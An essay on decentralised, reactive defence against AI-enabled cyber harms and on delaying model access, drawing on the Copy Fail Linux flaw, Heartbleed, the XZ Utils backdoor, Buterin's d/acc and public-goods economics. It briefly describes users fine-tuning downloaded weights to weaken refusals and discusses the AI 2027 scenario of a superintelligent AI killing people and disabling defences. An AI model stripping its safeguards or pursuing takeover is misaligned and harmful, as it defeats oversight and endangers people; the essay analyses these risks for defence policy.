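# Decentralised, reactive defence against AI-enabled harms, and whether delaying access contains them

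## What decentralised defence is, and what a delay is meant to buy

Decentralised defence is protection that many independent actors provide without central command. In computer security, these actors include the volunteers who maintain free software, the companies that package it, the researchers who search it for flaws and the people who run the machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more important, because a model that helps a volunteer find a weakness in a program can help an intruder find the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted growing evidence, drawn from AI companies' own security analyses, that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks.

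Societies can leave many small defenders to respond to threats as they appear. Developers and governments can also delay general access to a new AI capability so that defenders can use it first. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from software, where defensive work passes through many people in turn who do not work for one another.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

On 23 March 2026 Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The flaw dated from 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*, Lee found it with his firm's AI tool for analysing source code. The tool's makers, Xint Code (2026),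 who named the flaw Copy Fail, say the scan took about an hour.

Lee's report went to the kernel security team, a group of developers who handle such reports. Within two days developers had proposed and reviewed patches (code changes that remove a flaw), and on 1 April the fix entered the main version of the kernel. The team's work ends there. Greg Kroah-Hartman is a kernel maintainer, one of the people, often unpaid, who review changes to an open-source project and release its fixes. He explained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026) that the team sorts the reports, brings in the responsible developer, gets the fix merged and announces nothing to anyone. Asked whether Lee's report had described the flaw's severity, he could not remember, because hundreds of reports, if not thousands, had come in since.

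Few people run the main version of the kernel. Most use a distribution such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat, whose makers pick a kernel version, add other software and ship the updates. These distributors had to learn that this fix mattered, but little distinguished it from others. The kernel team gave the flaw a catalogue number on 22 April and a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 on 25 April, but *CVE-2026-31431* (Solar Designer, 2026) points out that the team scored 168 flaws above 7 that day. Solar Designer, who speaks for a private mailing list on which distributors receive early warnings, asked for direct notice of the worst flaws about a week before publication, and never more than 14 days before. Nobody told the distributors about this flaw. The list's rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, leave that to whoever reports a flaw, who is meant to tell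 the kernel team first and wait for the fix before telling the distributors.

Theori published the flaw on 29 April, with working attack code so that defenders could test their systems. That evening James (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, warned that the affected kernel lines older than version 6.18 still had no fix. The same day, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, shipped a stopgap that switched off the faulty component, and repaired kernels came later. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically every 24 hours by default, but Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, reminded users that they must still restart the machine. Until they do, the old kernel keeps running even though the new one is installed. The Record reported that patches and stopgaps began to reach users the day after disclosure, but that some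 systems remained unprotected. It also reported that a workaround circulating online failed on some distributions.

Governments responded at about the same time. On 30 April the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued an alert, *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026), advising organisations to patch and restart their systems and referring them to their distributors for details. On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It set a repair deadline of 15 May, but CyberInsider noted that this binds only federal civilian agencies, and CISA could only urge everyone else to act.

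Security professionals have a standard description of this chain. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a long-established centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists six phases:

1. discovery of the flaw;
2. a report to the software's maker, or to a coordinator;
3. validation of the report, and a decision on its priority;
4. remediation, usually a patch;
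5. public awareness;
6. deployment, when the fix reaches the systems in use.

A companion page, CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, lists the roles as finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer. The deployer, who runs the machines, is hardly involved until the final phase, which it carries out alone. None of these parties has authority over the others. For example, the Linux kernel team cannot order Canonical to ship a fix, and Canonical cannot order a hospital to restart its servers.

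### Decentralised is one thing, reactive another

Reactive defence begins after a threat, flaw or attack has become known. A decentralised community can act before then and a central authority can respond late, though people often assume otherwise. CISA, for example, is a central agency that can compel part of the US government to act, but its catalogue is reactive by design because it lists a flaw on evidence that attackers are already exploiting it (CISA, 2026).

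Scattered projects can prepare without giving up their independence. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up a response team, a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches and a list of people to warn before publication. A project can do all of this before anyone reports a vulnerability. Solar Designer's request for a week's notice would likewise have given distributors time to act while leaving each free to decide what to do.

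Decentralisation also varies between the steps of a defence. A small group merges a kernel fix for everybody, but a very large number of separate owners must install it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use this difference as one test of how easily a defence spreads. A website's owner can correct its code once for all visitors, whereas other remedies require many individuals to act.

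Defenders are also unequal. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, contrasts banks and technology firms that pay specialists to watch their networks around the clock with small organisations that can afford neither large teams nor the most talented people. The target of an attack may also rely on others to defend it, since a firm can buy antivirus software from one company and protection against floods of traffic from another. Lohn's list of attackers includes states, criminal groups, terrorists, political activists, disloyal insiders and people who break into systems for fun with tools they did not write. A new AI capability will not help all of these equally.

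### How AI capability spreads

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, usually runs first on its developer's own computers. Customers send it requests over the internet but don't get a copy of it. The developer can therefore check who they are, watch for misuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. At this stage the capability is scarce and often expensive.

The capability then gets cheaper as chips improve, engineers find ways to run the same model with less computation, and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones (distillation). A village council, a volunteer project or a gang of fraudsters can then afford work that only a well-funded laboratory could pay for before. Meanwhile, rival developers build models with similar abilities, and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense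 Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) sets out the features that govern this spread, including who may use a model and at what price, how easily others can alter it, how its developer releases it, and how readily it runs on ordinary equipment. It cites GPT-J, an open model small enough for people to adopt quickly and widely, for both good and harmful purposes.

Nobody can recall a model after that point. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that together determine what it produces, and they are stored in a file. Anyone who has downloaded the file has the model's full capability, can copy it to others, and can run it on a machine with no connection to the developer. The developer's account checks, monitoring and ability to switch the model off depend on its own servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. Developers also train models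 to refuse harmful requests, and downloaded copies retain that training, but a user with the weights can train the model further and weaken those refusals. Existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the file from its website or changes the licence.

Users of a faulty program have a reason to install the corrected version, since it protects them, but a person who means to misuse a dangerous model has good reason to keep the old version.

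### What a delay is meant to buy

Delay-based containment means holding back general access to a capability so that defenders can put defences in place before attackers have it. The most common form is restricted release, in which a developer gives selected users, usually vetted defenders, access to a model before releasing it to the public, or instead of doing so.

AI developers took the idea from software security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the maker before making it public. Shevlane and Dafoe trace this back to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and released them in stages, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them also objected that software flaws are often kept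 secret for only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several.

The comparison is also inexact because someone who finds Copy Fail and keeps quiet about it is waiting for one repair, while a developer who withholds a model that can find thousands of such flaws is waiting for thousands of repairs, in programs with different maintainers.

The useful quantity is the lead, the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of it. This differs from the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model. In an invented example, a closed model gains a new ability in January, vetted defenders get access in February, and an open-weight model catches up in October. The capability lag is nine months, but if a criminal group uses a stolen account to access the closed model in April, the lead is only two months. Theft, deception, rival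 developers and delays in giving defenders access can all make the lead shorter than the lag. The lead can also be longer than the lag if attackers need time to learn what the open model can do for them. Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

Exposure is the share of systems or people still open to an attack at a given time, and it shows what defenders have done with the lead. A patch reduces exposure only when it takes effect on a machine. When Copy Fail was disclosed, the fix had been in the main kernel for four weeks, but a great many machines were as vulnerable as they had been in March.

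In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers have had no time to fix. An N-day is a flaw that has already been disclosed or fixed but remains open on unpatched systems, where N is the number of days since the disclosure or fix. Infosecurity Magazine used the term loosely when it called Copy Fail a zero-day, because a fix already existed when the news broke. But some older kernel lines had not yet received the fix, so people running them were still exposed.

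Delaying access hampers decentralised defence in particular, because a restricted release reaches the defenders whom a developer knows and trusts, and these tend to be large organisations. A volunteer who maintains a neglected but widely used program may wait as long for access as criminals do. Corsi and colleagues make the more general point that restricting access lowers the risk of unauthorised use but also limits the spread of defensive applications.

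### The offence-defence balance

How much a lead is worth depends on the harm. The offence-defence balance describes how much harm attackers can do for a given effort by each side. The idea comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states were to fight. On land, by an old rule of thumb, an invader needs three times the defender's force. Lohn finds no consensus on who has the advantage in cyberspace, though many writers believe the attacker does, and he collects nine arguments for each side. Attackers, for example, need only one success and choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the systems that attackers must cross, can watch their own networks, and outnumber the attackers. Lohn also finds that people use the term for different things, including spending, damage and political leverage. He doubts that a single balance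 is worth defining and prefers to ask which side AI will help, concluding that it will help each in some respects.

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the concept to knowledge by asking whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends partly on whether a good remedy exists and what it takes to get it to everyone who needs it.

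Software flaws do well on these tests. Attackers may find the flaw independently, a patch usually takes weeks at most and removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Copy Fail supports the claim about making patches more strongly than the claim about delivering them.

Other harms look harder to defend against. Publishing how to make a new virus does little to help defenders if nobody can produce a vaccine, and decades of work have not produced one for HIV. A drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and hit it at many points, so no cheap barrier will stop it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

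It is harder to say whether AI models favour attack or defence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) discusses Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative conclusion that open publication will increasingly favour attackers as models grow more capable, and stresses that many factors could make this prediction wrong. Corsi and colleagues think attack often has a natural advantage, since exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them. They add that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Their point about coordination is weaker where one patch can protect millions of machines, provided the owners install it.

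It is still unclear whether small actors, each deciding for themselves, can respond well enough, and at which step they fall behind. It is also unclear whether a delay helps if attackers and defenders gain the same capability at almost the same time. With equal tools and an equal start, an attacker only has to find one flaw and write one attack, while defenders have to find the flaw, repair it, pass the repair to distributors and persuade users to restart their computers. But a repair, once installed, stops every attacker from using that flaw, and makers of closed software can search source code that outsiders have never seen.

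## Theories of defence by many small actors

Writers who expect scattered defenders to cope with dangerous technology disagree about why they will. Some want inventors to favour tools that protect people. Others rely on the number of people looking for faults, on knowledge that only local people have, or on protections at the places where attacks arrive.

### Technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out the most explicit programme. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) named it d/acc, in contrast to "e/acc", a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. A sequel, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), expands the name to decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin wants people to work on inventions that make protection easier than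 attack, as long as these don't hand more power to a central authority.

Buterin uses geography to connect defence with decentralisation. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons, and he thinks it has survived partly because its mountains make invasion difficult. Upland peoples in South-East Asia also stayed independent this way, while the open Eurasian steppe offered no such protection. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. He hopes defensive inventions can protect everyone as mountains protected the Swiss.

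His examples fall into four groups. Physical defence includes ordinary resilience, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Biological defence covers air filters, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect air, wastewater tests for new diseases, and vaccines that people can make locally from published instructions. Cyber defence covers security chips in phones, browsers that isolate web programs from the rest of the machine, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. He treats information defence separately because people often disagree about who the attacker is. He praises Community Notes, which shows corrections to posts on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

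Buterin also has a practical reason to prefer protection to punishment. He advised Gitcoin, which divides grants among software projects according to public donations, and proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's grant. Many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups deal badly with harmful behaviour, and noted that even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about it to a central board. Protective measures such as air filters avoid this difficulty because they work without anyone having to agree on who is guilty.

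Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applied the programme to an extreme case. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the defenders' capabilities stay the same in the scenario while the attacker's grow enormously. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. These multiply to an 18-fold reduction, and he believes a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop even measles. The usual estimate is that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or less, but a tenfold reduction would not. The inputs are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone adopts all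 three measures.

Buterin is even more hopeful about software. If everyone has good AI tools for finding flaws, developers can run them on each new version before release and leave attackers little to find. According to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he now expects AI-assisted formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as intended, to become one of security's most important tools. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, also think defence will probably win eventually, especially in systems that are easy to patch and verify, such as phones and browsers. But cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are also networked, and Schneier and Raghavan expect perhaps a few years of constant hacking before things settle. Buterin's argument is about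 code that developers check before release, whereas Copy Fail was already running on a great many machines.

Buterin names three conditions for his d/acc countermeasures to work in the *AI 2027* scenario. The leading AI must not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, and it must not be able to disable everyone's computer defences at once or dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he considers blanket opposition to open-weight models increasingly risky.

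That argument counts against restricted release, which deliberately puts a few actors ahead, but not against slowing everyone down. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three. In 2023 he asked people on three platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. To his surprise, they overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he named.

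**If defence is too slow.** The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people concerned with AI safety, who said dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, long before the world could build all these defences. In the 2025 sequel, he answers by saying which rules he would support if the risk were high and perhaps five years away.

He begins with legal liability. He would hold users liable because they decide what an AI does, and also the companies that build or offer it, because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He suggests also holding liable the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking, during a catastrophic act. This would give the owner of a neglected server a reason to install the fix and restart it. The threat of a lawsuit would be a weaker incentive for a small charity with no security staff and little money to lose.

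If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets the hardware keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign their approval every week. The same signatures would work on all devices, so a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops. Buterin calls both liability and the cut in computing power stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. A pause would give people time to install air filters and repair old software, but defenders who rely on large AI models would also lose computing power.

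Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to hunt down every wolf, but thinks societies often have to pursue the attackers. They deal with murder by pursuing murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He also fears that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems tolerable, because building physical infrastructure takes years, as would an AI takeover.

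The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast capability grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that if leader and follower grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant, while faster growth widens it. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

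Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI can be expected to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. His objection applies to ordinary technology as well. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points towards an answer by noting that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not said how markets should change. Under Buterin's later proposal, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgements across a whole network of software. He hopes this will fund obscure components that popular votes overlook.

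Yudkowsky's objection is the most damaging, because d/acc depends on defences being ready in time. Some defences did arrive before AI made attacks easier. Browser makers isolated web programs and phone makers added security chips, but those companies were improving products they sold. A volunteer-run software component may have no such company behind it.

### Many reviewers

Open-source programmers had their own theory of scattered defence long before this. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond studied how Linus Torvalds developed the Linux kernel with volunteers across the internet. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summed up the method as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named this Linus's Law. People tend to forget that his formal version requires a large enough group of testers and co-developers, as the university course notes *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*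 record. Under the law, someone in such a group will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone will see how to fix it. Torvalds told Raymond that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is the bigger challenge.

Adding reviewers can raise the chance that someone spots a flaw. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a probability *p* of spotting it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, a single reviewer will almost certainly miss the flaw, while a hundred have a 63 per cent chance of catching it and 500 have a chance above 99 per cent. But *n* includes only people who really look, and they have to look in different ways. If none of them can see the flaw, *p* is zero and extra reviewers make no difference.

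**Heartbleed** showed how small *n* can be. OpenSSL is free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. From March 2012 it contained a mistake in its "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that its connection to another still works by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender states the message's length, which OpenSSL failed to check. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys.

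Anyone could have read the faulty code during the two years before Heartbleed became public in April 2014. Two sets of professionals found the flaw separately, Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon. Raymond responded that there had been no eyeballs on the code. He had a point, since OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. But his answer makes the law hard to apply, because nobody can tell from outside how many people have read a program carefully. Millions may use it, each assuming that somebody else has checked. Unlike many everyday bugs, Heartbleed also caused no crash that an ordinary user would notice and report.

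**XZ Utils** raised a different problem because its flaw was deliberate. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained this set of compression tools, found in most Linux distributions, largely alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 issued one with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines.

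Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, exposed the tampering on 29 March 2024. While measuring database performance, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. By then the tampered versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

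Open code helped Freund because he could trace a small delay in one program to the source code of another. But more people reading the public code would probably not have caught the backdoor. Its author had disguised the main part as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the repository where developers normally read changes. Freund noticed the backdoor because it slowed the program down, so he might have missed a faster one. Nobody knows how many other backdoors have gone unnoticed.

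AI makes it much cheaper to add reviewers, as the discovery of Copy Fail showed. But runs of the same model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand runs will probably find fewer bugs than a thousand independent readers would. Attackers can also run the same search. Torvalds's view that finding a bug is the bigger challenge also fits Copy Fail poorly, because the slow part was getting the fix to the machines.

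### Local knowledge and self-organised groups

The people who install fixes know things that a central authority does not. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, and would be out of date before a planner could collect it. He therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide, with prices supplying what that person needs to know about the rest of the world. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users use less of it, even if they never learn what caused the shortage.

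The first half of this argument applies well to computer security. A hospital technician knows which server supports the operating theatres and when it can safely restart, and a government agency does not. The second half applies poorly, because the technician has no price from which to judge how urgent a repair is or how much an infected server might harm other people. The distributors in the Copy Fail case had plenty of local knowledge, but they lacked a warning that only the finder and the kernel team could have given them.

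Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people cooperate without relying on prices or central command. She and her husband Vincent developed the idea of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies act independently but take account of one another. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small and medium-sized departments often patrolled at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories worked better when they were larger.

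Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined groups that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, in some cases for centuries. One of them, the Swiss village of Törbel, had a rule from 1517 that no villager could send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting groups tended to meet, but an anonymous attacker in another country undermines half of them.

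| Ostrom's condition | What happens with an anonymous attacker abroad |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fails: anyone with a connection can reach an exposed machine |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Can hold among defenders |
| Members can help change the rules | Can hold among defenders |
| Members, or people answerable to them, monitor behaviour | Largely fails: defenders may see the attack but not who is behind it |
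| Penalties that start small and grow | Fails: a banned attacker returns under a new name |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Fails: the attacker has no reason to take part |
| Governments respect the group's right to organise | Can hold at home, though another state may shelter the attacker |
| Small groups sit within larger ones | Can hold, and helps warnings to travel |

Ostrom's work is therefore of little use for restraining attackers, and more useful for understanding how defenders can manage what they share. The private mailing list for Linux distributors, for example, has a defined membership and a time limit on secrecy, and a member who leaked a warning would have something to lose. Even here, her findings may not fully apply, because the groups she studied had between 50 and 15,000 members, each group was within one country, and members depended heavily on the shared resource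 and could expect to meet again. Many open-source contributors know each other only by username. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust inside one project, and the other contributors had no easy way to find out who was behind the name.

### Resilience where attacks arrive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry less about identifying the attacker. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the models, where attackers use the models against their targets. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to obtain passwords or other access. A criminal might ask a model to write a persuasive message, and the model has no information showing whether the message is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes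 from how the criminal combines several innocent-looking steps. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack no matter who or what wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the broader policy resilience, using Marchant and Stevens's definition of the term as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage afterwards, for instance by building early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping software developers adopt AI for defence. They also cautiously support open models and a diverse set of regulators, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever appeared.

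Proponents of defence by many small actors reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. Relying on a few suppliers also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread among the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

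Resilience works only if defenders adopt new AI tools about as quickly as attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do, and that Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. But they also report that, although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have the worst consequences, which would include hospitals and power companies.

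The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of the risks. He argues that AI develops abilities even its makers do not foresee, and that this can justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but considers jobs the wrong thing to ask about.

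Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so they base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance and resilience. Their precedent is fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years been better than people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them, yet they became a core tool of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

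The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because a fuzzer only detects crashes, and a skilled person must still work out whether an attacker could exploit them. A model that can also write the attack does much of that work, which helps attackers who lack the skill. A working attack also helps defenders decide which crashes to fix first, but they still have to write and install the fixes.

The two are also more open to delay in this reply than in their original essay. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that well-run testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they want governments to use that time to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses search their own systems for weaknesses.

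Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal for resilience is most vulnerable in its reliance on polycentric governance, in which legislators provide money, agencies pass on warnings and many local bodies act on them. They concede that the US federal government is not good at such work. The executive branch can issue an order to a few AI companies on its own, which makes that approach tempting. They warn that if governments rely on such orders and neglect everything else, a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could undo the protection, and the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared.

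## Which defence tasks small actors can share, and which they cannot

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A repaired version of OpenSSL is a public good, because a bank that gave nothing towards the repair can download the same file as a donor. Each user therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the result while leaving the work to others. The damage from free-riding depends on how people's separate efforts combine.

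### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities, and the economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a chapter from 2004, applied all three to computer systems. If *n* people make efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the effort that counts, *F*, is one of these:

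- total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- best shot: *F* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Varian pictures a city under attack. If everyone works on one wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, the attackers climb over the lowest part. If the city has several walls, its safety depends only on the highest one.

In his model, the system works with probability *P*(*F*), which rises with effort, but more and more slowly. Person *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and loses *c*ᵢ for each of their *x*ᵢ units of effort, so their expected payoff is *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Each person stops when the loss from another unit of effort would exceed their own expected gain from it, and ignores everyone else's gain.

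To illustrate the differences, suppose that *P*(*F*) is 1 − e^(−*F*) and each unit of effort costs 1. A web-hosting company gains 10 if the system works, and a small charity gains 4. Acting alone, the company would stop at 90 per cent reliability and the charity at 75 per cent.

| How efforts combine | Who works if nobody coordinates | Reliability | Reliability that is best for the two together |
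|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The company | 90% | 92.9% |
| Weakest link | Both, at the charity's level | 75% at most | 85.7% |
| Best shot | Either one alone | 90% or 75% | 92.9% |

When security depends on total effort, the charity free-rides because the company already does more than the charity would have done for itself. When it depends on the weakest link, the company gains nothing by working harder than the charity. Lower levels of effort are stable too, including none at all, since nobody gains by strengthening one link when the other is broken. Varian finds that people reach the highest stable level if they act in turn and can see what the others have done.

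In the best-shot case, the person with the most to gain relative to cost may leave the work to someone else, although Varian says that only that person will contribute. In the example, if the charity has already done its share, the company gets 7.5 by doing nothing and only about 6.7 by doing the job properly itself, so it leaves the system at 75 per cent. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, found a similar possibility among attackers, where the members with the most at stake may leave all the work to someone who cares less. OpenSSL was in a similar position before Heartbleed, with one full-time developer maintaining code that far richer organisations relied on.

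If 100 companies like the one in the example share a total-effort task, they still stop at 90 per cent, although 99.9 per cent would now be best for the group. If they share a weakest-link task, they choose 90 per cent and that is also best for the group, because every company has to pay for each improvement. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that free-riding does less damage in weakest-link tasks and more in best-shot tasks. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the pattern in experiments. Hirshleifer thought it also explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

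But that reassuring result holds only when people have similar costs and stakes. When costs differ, Varian finds that larger groups become more reliable at total-effort tasks. They become less reliable at weakest-link tasks, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. Defenders of computer systems differ enormously, as Lohn's contrast between banks and small organisations showed. The owner of a forgotten server may also not know that anyone else depends on it, and so may feel little of the sense of duty that Hirshleifer saw in disasters.

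### A hundred searchers and a hundred systems

Suppose 100 people search a program independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4 per cent. Now suppose 100 people each run one of 100 connected systems, and each system has a 99 per cent chance of being secure. The chance that all of them are secure is 0.99^100, or 36.6 per cent. With 500 systems, it falls below 1 per cent. To raise the chance for 100 systems to about 90 per cent, each owner would need a system with a 99.9 per cent chance of being secure.

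So large numbers help with searching but are a disadvantage when every system must be secure. On average only one of the 100 systems is insecure, though, which may be tolerable if an intruder who gets into it can't go any further.

Both calculations assume that people succeed or fail independently. If the 100 searchers form ten groups whose members all notice the same things, their chance of finding the flaw drops from 63.4 to 9.6 per cent. The connected systems, by contrast, are more likely to all be secure if their defences succeed or fail together. If one company updates all 100 machines together and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all are secure 99 per cent of the time, though each failure leaves all 100 open at once.

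Searchers may also try less hard because they know others are looking. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that, because of this free-riding, assigning more people to the same job can make a system less reliable. For example, if 200 reviewers each look only a third as carefully as the original 100 did, their combined chance of finding the flaw is about 49 per cent.

### When the searchers use the same AI models

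An AI model's effort doesn't drop because others are searching, but repeated searches may still find many of the same bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 open-source projects for 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. A single run of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9 per cent of them on average, and five runs together found 26.7 per cent. Five independent searches with the same success rate would have found about 58 per cent if all the bugs had been equally hard to find.

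Switching models helped only partly, because models tended to miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87 per cent chance of finding a bug that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but a 5 per cent chance of finding one that Luna missed every time.

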